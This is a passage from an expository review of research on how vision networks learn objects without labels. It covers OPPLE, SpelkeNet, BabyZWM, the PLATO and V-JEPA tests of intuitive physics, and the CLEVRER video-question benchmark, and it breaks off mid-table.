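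| FG-ARI | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| IoU | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Viewing angle of objects (correlation) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Distance of objects (correlation) | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Depth of pixels (correlation) | 0.92 | 0.33 |

OPPLE could still segment the scene but lost most of its ability to estimate depth. It did better on objects whose masks overlapped the true object with an IoU above 0.5, where the distance correlation was 0.48. But these tend to be the large and near objects, and a learner that doesn't have the true outlines can't tell which of its estimates belong to this group. This version also still received the camera parameters and the observer's movement, and assumed constant speeds. The experiment shows that a network can learn to outline objects without equations for rigid motion, but how well it located them in 3D depended heavily on those equations.

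### Spelke's principles in OPPLE

Day and colleagues compare their design with the four principles in Spelke's 1990 paper.

| Principle | In OPPLE |
|---|---|
| Rigidity | Assumed, through the equations for motion |
| Boundedness | Follows from the competition for pixels |
| No action at a distance | Follows from giving each object one velocity |
| Cohesion | Not required |

Rigidity is the clearest case, since the second version of OPPLE shows what happens without the equations. The match with boundedness is looser, because Spelke's principle is about solid things in space, while OPPLE constrains regions of an image. The shares of a pixel add up to 1, so a pixel can't belong completely to two objects, but OPPLE can still estimate the same position in the room for both.

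The principle of no action at a distance implies that things that move independently are separate objects. OPPLE gives each object a single velocity and rate of turning, so one slot can't accurately predict two things that move differently, and training to reduce the error separates them into different slots.

OPPLE doesn't enforce cohesion, so a mask may consist of two patches with a gap between them. The centre term doesn't prevent this, because the average position of two patches can lie in the gap. Day and colleagues conclude that cohesion may be less critical than the other principles, though more complex scenes might require it. The results on MOVi-E support this caution. A rule requiring an unbroken surface between any two points of an object would separate falling objects wherever there was a visible gap between them, even if they fell at the same speed.

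OPPLE provides little evidence about the principles of contact and continuity in Spelke's later list. Its training data excluded collisions, and after training it analyses each image separately, so it has no record of an object that has disappeared behind another. Unlike an infant, it therefore cannot expect a hidden box to stop a screen.

Day and colleagues also did not test the link to symbolic reasoning that they assert at the start of their paper. They measured segmentation, position and depth, but never gave the object codes to a system that applies rules or answers questions. OPPLE is evidence about how a learner could acquire object representations, but it leaves open whether those representations make reasoning easier.

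### What other 3D methods need

Other networks have learned 3D objects without object labels, but many need more information than OPPLE. O3V, for example, needs a video even after training, whereas OPPLE needs only one image. O3V divides the space around the camera into a grid of candidate objects. It gives each one a shape, a colour and a path, draws the resulting video, and compares it with the real one. Henderson and Lampert found that O3V separated cars in simulated traffic, though it sometimes split a car in two.

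*ROOTS* (2020) takes several views of a scene, groups the image regions that belong to the same object, builds a 3D representation of each object, and draws the scene from a new viewpoint. The ObSuRF network in *Decomposing 3D Scenes into Objects via Unsupervised Volume Segmentation* (2021) represents each object as a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. ObSuRF learned without labels for the identity, shape or position of individual objects.

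*SAVi++* (2022) adapted slots to real driving videos by training them to predict depth. It segmented complex objects without labels for their outlines or tracks, which earlier slot models for video had not managed on such footage. Day and colleagues object that measured depth is an unnatural training signal, since newborns don't have it.

A newer method, *ParticleSplat* (2026), represents a scene as a set of 3D particles, each with a position, size and appearance. It learns by drawing the scene from new viewpoints and discovers object masks in both simulated and real scenes. A user can move an object by changing its particles. Using the particles improved performance on robot manipulation tasks, which is more direct evidence that they are useful than a segmentation score.

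| Method | Information used in training, besides images | Input for a new scene |
|---|---|---|
| OPPLE | Self-motion and camera parameters | One image |
| O3V | Camera parameters for each video frame | Video and camera parameters |
| ROOTS | Camera positions | Several views and camera positions |
| SAVi++ | Measured depth | Video |
| ParticleSplat | Camera positions | Several views and camera positions |

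### Grouping by movement in real video

Networks that learn from ordinary video often lack exact information about how the camera moved. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (Gong, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only moments when the camera stands still. The method finds such moments in driving videos and segments the frames by optical flow, the shift of each point between one frame and the next. The resulting masks serve as training targets for DINOSAUR, the slot model that reconstructs pretrained features. The flow estimator was also trained without labels, so the whole procedure is unsupervised. It outperformed earlier methods on two sets of driving scenes.

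*Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses frames in which the camera moves. Its method groups neighbouring pixels if their flow differs by no more than 1.5. In the earlier example, the point on the moving object shifts by 4.8 pixels and a background point at the same place would shift by 1.1, so the method would put them in different groups. A stationary object can also stand out, because a moving camera makes near surfaces shift by a different amount from those behind them.

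Li and colleagues applied this method to 7,163 hours of driving and web video, which yielded 195 million usable frames, and then trained a network to reproduce the groups from single images. If *d* is the distance between the vectors of two pixels, the error is *d*² when the pixels belong to the same object and max(1 − *d*, 0)² when they belong to different ones. The error therefore falls as vectors from the same object move closer together and as vectors from different objects move apart, up to a distance of 1. In a second stage, the trained network proposed new masks, and the method kept those whose edges agreed with the flow, which increased the number of frames to 421 million.

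Depth estimates from the resulting features had an average relative error of 4.2% on a standard driving test, slightly below the 4.4% of DINOv3, a leading network that learns from images alone. For detecting objects in 3D, the features did better than DINOv3's in small networks but worse in large ones. Li and colleagues did not score the masks, so their results aren't directly comparable with OPPLE's. Their network also produces a dense representation, in which pixels of the same object have similar vectors, instead of slots.

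The OPPLE paper describes its method as an imitation of infant development and cites Kellman and Spelke as having shown that infants learn to perceive whole objects. But Kellman and Spelke tested only four-month-olds, so their experiments could not show whether the ability was learned.

### Spelke segments

*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) defines an object by common movement. A Spelke segment is a group of pixels that would move together if something pushed on them. A cup is a segment, but the logo printed on it and the wall behind it are not. Venkatesh and colleagues built SpelkeBench, a test of 500 images, largely by starting with photographs in which objects were already outlined and removing the outlines of anything people could not normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs.

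Their network, SpelkeNet, finds the segments by means of virtual pokes. It learned from about 7,000 hours of video to predict optical flow from a still image. To poke a cup, a program specifies a small movement at one point on it and indicates that the camera is still. SpelkeNet then predicts how everything else in the picture would move. The program repeats this for several directions and scores each pixel *p* by

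score(*p*) = average of *f* · *E*(*p*)

where *f* is the poke and *E*(*p*) is the predicted movement of the pixel. The dot product is large and positive when the two point the same way. Suppose the pokes have length 1 and go right, left, up and down. A pixel elsewhere on the cup might move 0.9 in the direction of each poke, for a score of 0.9. A passing car might move 0.6 to the right whatever happens to the cup. Its dot products are 0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0, which average to zero, so the program doesn't mistake the car for part of the cup.

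Given a point on each object, SpelkeNet reached an average IoU of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for SAM 2, which learned from human labels. When the programs had to find all the objects without points, SAM 2 had the higher IoU, 0.68 against 0.57, but it also produced many extra masks for logos, shadows and parts of objects. On a score that penalises these extras, SpelkeNet got 0.38 and SAM 2 got 0.17.

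This definition works better for editing photographs than outlines based on appearance. When Venkatesh and colleagues used the segments to move objects in photographs, the edited object overlapped its correct place with an IoU of 0.78, compared with 0.63 when they used SAM's masks with the same editing program. But the segment can depend on where one pushes. A poke at the bottom of a stack produces a segment that includes everything resting on top, much as Spelke's principles do not separate a horse from its rider while they move together.

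Labels also helped SpelkeNet indirectly, because its training targets came from SEA-RAFT, a supervised program for estimating flow. A later system from the same laboratory, described in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), can extract flow from its own predictions. It also obtains depth by predicting what the scene would look like if the camera moved sideways. With OPPLE's focal length of 64 pixels and a sideways move of 0.5, a point 4 units away would shift by 8 pixels and one 2 units away by 16. OPPLE uses depth to predict a new view, whereas this system predicts the view first and calculates depth from it. The later system scored an average IoU of 0.65 on SpelkeBench.

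### Learning from a child's point of view

The closest recent counterpart to OPPLE's comparison with infants is *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), which trained a network called BabyZWM on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by children. The network receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches from a frame a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The complete frame shows what things look like, so the extra patches mainly show how those things have moved.

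BabyZWM needs no measured self-motion, camera parameters or equations for rigid motion. After training, a program finds an object by moving one patch of it and checking which other pixels move in the network's prediction. The program keeps the corners of the picture fixed to indicate that the camera is still. On SpelkeBench, BabyZWM did about as well as some networks trained on labelled photographs, though slightly worse than SAM 2. Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, it also identified the further of two points with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child performed similarly on most tests.

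BabyZWM learned depth earlier in training than segmentation, reaching 80% of its eventual improvement after 4.6% of training for depth and 69.8% for segmentation. Day and colleagues had also noticed that OPPLE learned the overall depth of the room before it learned to separate objects. Both observations fit Spelke's proposal that the visual system finds surfaces in space before it groups them into objects. However, Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how difficult the tests are and how they are scored.

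Aw and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the view that infants need extensive innate knowledge of objects. They suggest that the innate part could be the network's design, its learning method and the procedures for extracting depth or objects, while experience supplies the rest. The results depend heavily on those procedures. When the team segmented objects by comparing BabyZWM's internal vectors instead of moving patches, BabyZWM did worse than DINOv3. The recordings also came from children aged about five months and older, and the single child was at least nine months old, whereas four-month-olds already perceive a moving rod as whole behind a block. The experiment therefore shows that a child's visual experience contains enough information to learn about objects, but not that younger infants learn this way.

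BabyZWM keeps no lasting representation of each object, so a program has to perturb the image again whenever it needs a segment. Because the network works with only two frames, Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence, which requires memory over a longer period.

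## Impossible events shown to PLATO and V-JEPA 2

Other researchers have adapted the violation-of-expectation method from infant research to test networks for object permanence. Among the networks tested, PLATO keeps a separate code for each object, while V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 use dense representations. Both kinds of network do better than chance on some tests, but recent experiments cast doubt on whether the scores measure expectations about objects. If they do, they suggest that a learner can expect what infants expect with or without object codes.

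### Surprise as prediction error

Experimenters can't measure how long a network looks at a video, but they can measure how badly it predicts one. The network receives the beginning of the video and predicts what comes next, and a program computes the distance between the prediction and the actual continuation. The sum of these distances is the surprise score:

*S* = Σₜ distance(prediction for time *t*, actual video at time *t*)

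"Surprise" here means only prediction error. Ordinary videos can also be hard to predict, so a busy scene where nothing impossible happens might score 30, while a quiet scene with an impossible event scores 10.4. Experimenters therefore compare each impossible video with a nearly identical possible one. If the possible version of the quiet scene scores 10.0, the network gets the pair right because the impossible version scores higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

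The two videos must also not differ in some simple visual way that gives the answer away. The videos made for PLATO avoid this by exchanging endings. In one set, a plank falls over a spot where an object may be standing:

| Event | Beginning | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Object on the spot | Plank rests on the object |
| Possible | Empty spot | Plank lies flat |
| Impossible | Object on the spot | Plank lies flat |
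| Impossible | Empty spot | Plank stays propped up |

At one moment the plank hides the spot, so the frame looks the same with or without the object. Cutting the two possible videos at this frame and swapping their endings produces the two impossible ones. Together, the two impossible videos contain the same images as the two possible ones, and even the same pairs of successive images. To tell the possible videos from the impossible ones, a network has to use information from before the cut.

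### PLATO predicts one object at a time

An early model tested with such events was ADEPT, which Kevin Smith and colleagues presented in 2019. It represented objects explicitly and kept track of them while they were out of sight, but it relied on a physics engine that its programmers had built by hand. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, wanted a network that would learn how objects move. PLATO works in three steps:

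1. It receives each frame together with a mask for every object. An encoder turns the visible part of each object into a code of 16 numbers. There is room for eight codes, one of them for the floor.
2. An object buffer stores all the earlier codes of each object, and a recurrent network keeps a separate memory for each one.
3. Another network computes how the objects affect one another, and PLATO predicts the next code of each object.

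PLATO's encoder learns by reconstruction, and the rest of the model learns by prediction. The training set, part of a collection called Physical Concepts, has 300,000 computer-generated videos of two seconds each, about seven days in all. The videos show blocks and balls rolling, colliding, falling into containers and disappearing behind curtains, but they never show the events used in the tests.

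For comparison, Piloto and colleagues built "flat" versions of PLATO that encode the whole scene in one vector. The larger version's vector had 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight codes combined, and its predictor had about four million more weights than PLATO's. The table gives the percentage of test sets in which the two impossible videos had a higher combined surprise score than the two possible ones, averaged over five training runs.

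| Concept | Example of an impossible event | PLATO | Flat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes behind two pillars without crossing the gap | 89 | 71 |
| Directional inertia | A ball hits a block at an angle and rolls straight back | 73 | 69 |
| Solidity | A block falls through a container and the floor | 72 | 50 |
| Object persistence | A plank lies flat where an object stood | 68 | 51 |
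| Unchangeableness | Objects change places behind a curtain | 66 | 49 |

PLATO beat chance on all five concepts, while the flat version did so reliably only on continuity. The gap between the two was smallest for directional inertia, the only event that happens in full view. Even where PLATO did well, the differences in surprise were small. Piloto and colleagues divide the difference between the impossible and possible scores by their sum, which averaged 0.044 for continuity. That corresponds to about 9% more error on the impossible videos than on the possible ones, and the figure for solidity is about 2%.

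PLATO still averaged 75% when its predictor learned from only 50,000 videos, or 28 hours, but its encoder had already trained on all 300,000, so 28 hours understates how much video PLATO needed. PLATO also did well on three kinds of video from ADEPT without further training, even though they contained unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins. Two of the three imitate the drawbridge test given to infants, and PLATO scored 97% and 79% on them. It scored 77% on the third, in which a ball ends up on the wrong side of a wall.

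Piloto and colleagues conclude that learning these concepts depends critically on object codes. But PLATO received the correct masks, in the same order in every frame. When a ball came out from behind a pillar, its code returned to the same place in PLATO's memory, so PLATO didn't have to identify it as the same ball. Rutar and colleagues warn about this kind of help. The flat versions got no masks, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of object codes from that of the extra information in the masks.

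Piloto and colleagues acknowledge that the masks helped but say they weren't enough alone. PLATO showed no effect when it had masks and a trained encoder but an untrained predictor. They also note that another group's earlier model, which had masks but did not compute relations between objects, failed too. The fairest reading is that a network can learn how objects behave from a modest amount of video once something else has found and tracked them.

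They suggest that the advantage arises because object codes stop a network from fitting its training videos too closely. They call this explanation speculative, but it agrees with their informal observation that the gap between PLATO and the flat versions was considerably smaller when they trained early versions on videos more like the test events. The counting argument also implies that object codes matter most when a network faces unfamiliar scenes.

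### V-JEPA predicts hidden patches

V-JEPA, developed at Meta, learns from ordinary video without masks, labels or object codes. It cuts a video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the image over two frames. During training, a program hides a large region of the picture for the whole clip. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors, and a predictor uses them to estimate the vectors of the hidden blocks. A second encoder processes the full video and provides the correct answers. The error is

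*L* = ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖₁

where *ŷ* is the predicted vector, *y* is the correct one, and the bars mean that the absolute differences between matching numbers are added up. If *ŷ* is (0.5, 0.2) and *y* is (0.4, 0.5), the error is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

The second encoder is a slowly updated average of the first. This helps prevent a trivial solution in which every block gets the same vector and the error is zero. Because V-JEPA predicts vectors instead of pixels, it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

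In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA the first frames of a test video and had it predict the vectors of the later ones. They used the prediction error as the surprise score. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-made scenes, and in 66% and 62% of pairs from two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every IntPhys concept.

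Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics, and they suggest that V-JEPA's vectors capture the structure of objects implicitly. Their result also limits what can be concluded from PLATO's comparison, because it shows that a network without object codes can avoid at least some of the failures of PLATO's flat versions. Those versions compressed a whole scene into 128 numbers, whereas V-JEPA keeps a vector for every block and was trained on far more varied videos.

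The evidence is strongest for object permanence, continuity and constant shape. V-JEPA did not reliably outperform untrained networks on solidity and collisions, which depend on how objects affect each other. Garrido and colleagues report each network's best score on each concept across different numbers of initial frames.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested V-JEPA models on the videos made for PLATO. On continuity, a large V-JEPA scored about 68% and PLATO scored 89%. On directional inertia, all four V-JEPA models scored below 50% and PLATO scored 73%. The comparison is only rough because PLATO had the advantage of masks and of training videos from the same program, and the scoring differed slightly.

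### Harder videos

V-JEPA's success on IntPhys led another group at Meta to make a harder test. IntPhys 2 (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) has 1,416 realistic videos in which objects disappear behind other things or the camera turns away from them. The videos come in sets of four, so that each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight down a path unless a brick is in the way. The table compares results, in percent, on the main part of IntPhys 2 with those on the original test.

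| Tested | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

Cosmos is a video model from Nvidia, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model from Google that accepts video. Even these low scores overstate how well the models perform, because Bordes and colleagues report the best of about a dozen runs for most of them.

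Newer results are only slightly better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes to tell possible from impossible videos using the internal activity of several networks, including V-JEPA 2 and video generators. Accuracy on individual IntPhys 2 concepts ranged from about 55% to 68%. These probes learned from labelled examples, so they measure what information a network contains, not whether it predicts events correctly.

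The high scores on the original IntPhys may also be partly misleading. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test to remove a shortcut in how the scenes were rendered. On the new version, the best models they evaluated, including V-JEPA 2, reached only about 71%. Alam (2026) provides further evidence in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*. Probes on VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2, identified impossible IntPhys videos with about 70% accuracy, and did almost as well from the first layer as from the best one. A first layer has done little processing, so simple visual clues may be enough to reach that score.

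Villar-Corrales and colleagues also introduced IntPhys-X, which requires a model to combine sight and sound. One of its tasks is a version of the game with a ball and three cups. The model first learns from a video which sound goes with which movement, then hears a series of sounds and has to choose the picture that shows where the ball ended up. People were right 84% of the time. No model did better than chance, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 51%. A model can fail this task because it doesn't learn the sounds or because it loses track of the ball, but Gemini 4 Argon did much better on an easier task that also used unfamiliar sounds.

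### Two worlds that differ only where V-JEPA 2 can't see

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts at the place where a hidden object should be, rather than a surprise score, which is one number for a whole event. They made simple videos of a ball moving steadily along a row, with up to four rectangles moving elsewhere. Each video splits at a chosen frame into two versions, one in which the ball continues along its path and one in which it vanishes.

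From that frame on, they removed every block along the ball's path from the encoder's input. The remaining input is identical in both worlds, so it can't show which one is real. The predictor then fills in the vectors for the removed blocks. The encoder also processes each complete world, which gives two sets of reference vectors. If the prediction is closer to the vectors from the world with the ball, the test counts the ball as present.

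Xie and Alanwar call this a belief probe. Its main measure is the share of 60 scenes in which the ball counts as present, calculated in steps of two frames (0.27 seconds). As a control, they used the same missing region but never drew a ball, so any "present" result would come from a bias in the method. They also tested a trivial method that copies the last visible view. The table shows results for the middle-sized of three versions of V-JEPA 2.

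| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Control, no ball | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Control, no ball | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The share of scenes in which the moving ball was present fell from 92% to zero within a single step. The smaller and larger versions of V-JEPA 2 also lost it almost immediately. A stationary ball should be easier to predict because it stays in the same place, but after a second V-JEPA 2 kept it in only about half the scenes, fewer than if it had copied the last view.

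The decision is often close, however. To measure how close, Xie and Alanwar used the quantity

*e* = (‖*ẑ* − *z*(absent)‖₁ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*(present)‖₁) / ‖*z*(present) − *z*(absent)‖₁

where *ẑ* is the prediction and the other two vectors are the references. It is positive when the prediction is nearer the world with the ball. Suppose the references are 10 units apart, and the prediction is 10.0 units from the world with the ball and 9.7 from the world without it. Then *e* = (9.7 − 10.0) / 10 = −0.03. This was the average value for the moving ball after 0.27 seconds, compared with +0.014 at the start and −0.094 in the control. The prediction therefore keeps a trace of the ball, but usually too weak a trace to decide the comparison.

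The encoder is not the problem in these scenes. A probe trained on its vectors detected the ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball was only 8 pixels wide. This shows only that the encoder can detect a ball in its input. A better test of what it retains used a box that closed over the ball and carried it along. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe could tell from the encoder's vectors for the closed box whether a ball was inside, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. But when the box opened after about half a second, the predictor's output indicated a ball in only 5% of scenes, and the encoder's probe, applied to this output, found the ball in 2%.

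One reason may be that the predictor fills gaps mostly from nearby parts of the same frame. In ordinary training, the hidden region has visible neighbours at every moment, so the predictor can often do well without using the past. Xie and Alanwar tested this by letting the ball reappear in the last four frames. Adults would conclude the ball had been there all along, but the prediction changed only in the step just before the ball reappeared.

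The result also depends on how much of the picture is visible. During V-JEPA 2's training, about 90% of each clip is hidden. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much in their test, the middle-sized version kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two still lost it quickly. So at least one version can use earlier frames when few neighbouring blocks are visible.

### A quick fix, and a benchmark that misses it

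Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 more steps, keeping the encoder unchanged, on computer-generated scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. Before this training, the model almost never predicted the ball in a moving box. Afterwards it did so in every scene, for up to 2.9 seconds, and was still correct when the box had always been empty or the ball had left the picture. With backgrounds from real video, it predicted the ball in the box in 85% to 97% of scenes.

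This is strong evidence that a network can track a hidden object without slots. But the training scenes came from the same program as the test, so success on the test is not surprising. The trained predictor also kept placing the ball in the hidden region for much of the gap, even when the last frames of a scene showed that the ball had gone. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe what it learned as a prior, an assumption that later evidence doesn't easily change.

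The same training raised the IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, which seems to confirm that the benchmark measures object permanence. To check, the researchers trained other copies of the predictor on similar scenes without the special training on boxes. In one set of scenes the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third the objects jumped to random places in every frame. They scored IntPhys in two ways. One method always gives the network two initial frames, and the other tries several numbers of initial frames and takes the lowest surprise.

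| Extra training | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Moving ball present after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Moving objects | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Still objects | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Jumping objects | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

None of these predictors reliably predicted a ball in a closed box, but with two initial frames the first did at least as well on IntPhys as the one trained on boxes. The predictor trained on still objects also did well on IntPhys, although it soon lost track of a moving ball. Even training on jumping objects, which gives a network no basis for predicting that anything will stay where it was, improved the score. Part of the gain apparently comes from adapting to computer-made scenes.

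In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar trained both the encoder and the predictor on real videos of hands, with a computer-drawn coin added to the palm. After this training, V-JEPA 2 could distinguish a closed hand holding a coin from one whose coin had been taken away first, though the test used only a few videos. But its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance. Xie and Alanwar conclude that, for these networks, IntPhys scores don't track the belief that their probe measures. The extra training on boxes did not improve performance on IntPhys 2 either.

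Xie and Alanwar's experiment allows only a limited comparison with PLATO. The scenes were simple and artificial, and their calculation of the lowest-surprise score did not reproduce the published results for V-JEPA. The results show that V-JEPA 2's predictor made poor use of information about hidden objects. They do not show that a network with object codes would do better on the same test, because Xie and Alanwar tested no network with slots or a built-in memory for objects.

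Other networks also had trouble. VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, lost track of almost every object once it was out of view. Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of video, predicted that a ball would remain in a stationary box for about two seconds but not in a moving one. The infants in the drawbridge experiment had to remember a stationary box behind a screen, so a network could pass a similar test and still fail to track a hidden object that moves.

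### What a surprise score can show

Researchers disputed whether infants in the drawbridge experiment looked longer at an event because it was impossible or because its motion was familiar. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) separated similar explanations for V-JEPA 2. They made videos of a sphere falling above either a solid platform or an opening, and in each setting the sphere either stopped at platform level or kept falling.

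| Setting | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the sphere stopped, whether or not stopping was physically possible. An error that reflected physical possibility would be higher for the impossible event in each row, but this was true only for the opening, where the sphere cannot stop. For the solid platform, the error was higher for the possible event. An experimenter who tested only the opening would therefore have reported that the model could distinguish possible from impossible events.

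In the same study, Hristov and colleagues also tested whether a fixed error threshold could separate possible from impossible videos. They chose the threshold using one set of scenes and applied it to another. It correctly classified 81% of the videos with an opening but only 27% of those with a platform, and it flagged about 69% of all the possible videos as impossible. A network may thus contain information about physics even if its prediction error does not reliably indicate whether an event is possible. Probes trained on V-JEPA 2's vectors identified impossible events in IntPhys 2 with about 58% accuracy, a little better than chance.

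Prediction error can also rise for reasons unrelated to physics. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a smaller predictive network, reports higher surprise when an object suddenly jumps to a new place. Hristov and colleagues found that in this network and two others, a colour change alone also raised the error. In a version of V-JEPA 2, repeating a single still frame often produced more error than the original moving video. Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 on filmed magic tricks and found that its error followed the amount of movement, not the moments that people rated as surprising.

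One way to make the score more specific is to measure it only where the impossible event becomes visible. Xu and Cai marked those places and times in videos from Physical Concepts and compared the local error with the usual average over the whole picture. They give a detailed count for a V-JEPA trained on video from cameras worn by children:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct by both measures | 47 |
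| Correct only by the local measure | 24 |
| Correct only by the overall measure | 19 |
| Wrong by both | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs (28.7%). Sometimes errors elsewhere in the picture outweighed a correct local difference. In other cases the network was right only because of errors far from the event, so its correct answer was no evidence that it had expected anything about the object. But this network was at an early stage of training and did no better than chance by either measure. By the end of training the measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but accuracy was still close to 50%.

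Location also affected the scores of better networks. When Xu and Cai counted only the relevant places, the continuity score of another V-JEPA trained on children's video fell from about 80% to 54%, while that of a large V-JEPA trained on internet video rose from 68% to 73%. A network can therefore score well overall for the wrong reason, though this isn't always the case.

These problems also bear on whether video is enough to learn intuitive physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues suggest that changing the amount or kind of video may not be enough, and that a learner may also need information about its own actions and movements.

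Their results fit this suggestion but don't establish it. When every network scores near chance, the test can't show which kind of training is better. Su and colleagues also found that the surprise scores for possible and impossible versions of the same event rose and fell almost together, so small random differences could decide which average was higher. The training fix for V-JEPA 2 used only video, with no information about actions, but it still changed the predictor's predictions about the inside of a closed box.

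## Rules applied to learned objects: CLEVRER and abstract visual patterns

A surprise score can be evidence that a network predicts that an object will persist, but not that it can use the object in a rule. Researchers test for rule use by asking questions about what objects did in a video, or by teaching a network a pattern with a few shapes and testing it on the same pattern with other shapes. Some systems answer by running a human-written program on the learned objects. Others have no such program, and their success suggests that object codes can support some reasoning without one.

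### Questions about colliding objects

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) contains 20,000 computer-made videos with about 305,000 questions. Each video lasts five seconds and shows cubes, spheres and cylinders that slide across a table and collide. The objects are metal or rubber and come in eight colours, so there are 48 possible kinds. No video contains two objects of the same kind, so a description such as "the green metal cube" fits only one of them.

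| Question type | What it asks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What happened, for example how many metal objects were moving at the end | One word |
| Explanatory | What was responsible for an event | Up to four options |
| Predictive | What will happen after the video ends | Two options |
| Counterfactual | What would happen without a certain object | Up to four options |

More than one option can be right, and a system gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly. Random guessing therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of success with four options and a 1 in 4 chance with two.

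Every question comes with a program that computes its answer from a list of objects and a list of events. One question in the set is "What shape is the second object to collide with the green object?" Suppose the video shows a green cube, a red sphere and a blue cylinder, with three collisions:

1. The green cube hits the red sphere.
2. The red sphere hits the blue cylinder.
3. The green cube hits the blue cylinder.

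The program then runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Select the green object | Green cube |
| Select the collisions that involve it | Collisions 1 and 3 |
| Take the second of these | Collision 3 |
| Find the green cube's partner in it | Blue cylinder |
| Return the partner's shape | Cylinder |

Answering an explanatory question requires tracing a chain of causes. For example, collision 1 is partly responsible for collision 2 because it sent the sphere towards the cylinder. To answer a counterfactual question, a system has to go beyond the list of events and work out how the remaining objects would have moved if one had been absent. Without the green cube, collisions 1 and 3 would not have happened, and collision 2 might not have happened either, because nothing would have hit the sphere.

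### NS-DR runs a program, ALOE does not

Yi and colleagues built a system called NS-DR that runs these programs. It is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and it has four parts:

1. One network finds the objects in each frame and identifies their colour, material and shape. It learned from 4,000 frames with outlines and labels.
2. A second network predicts how the objects move and collide. It represents the scene as a graph with one node per object, so it can simulate the scene without the cube by deleting the cube's node and predicting the motion again.
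3. A third network translates the question into a program. It reached its full accuracy with 1,000 example programs.
4. Hand-written Python code runs the program.

Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, replaced all of this with a more general network, ALOE. MONet, an earlier unsupervised network, first divides each frame into eight slots of 16 numbers each. ALOE takes the 200 slots from 25 frames and passes them, with the words of the question, to a transformer, a network in which every item in a list can draw information from every other item (self-attention). Each slot can therefore draw on any other slot in any frame, and on any word.

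ALOE learns from the correct answers, without outlines, object labels or example programs. It also trains on a second task, filling in hidden slots. MONet sometimes moves an object from one slot to another between frames, but the transformer can still follow the object.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each system answered correctly, including versions of ALOE with one part changed.

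| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| ALOE | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| Image regions instead of objects | 74.9 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |
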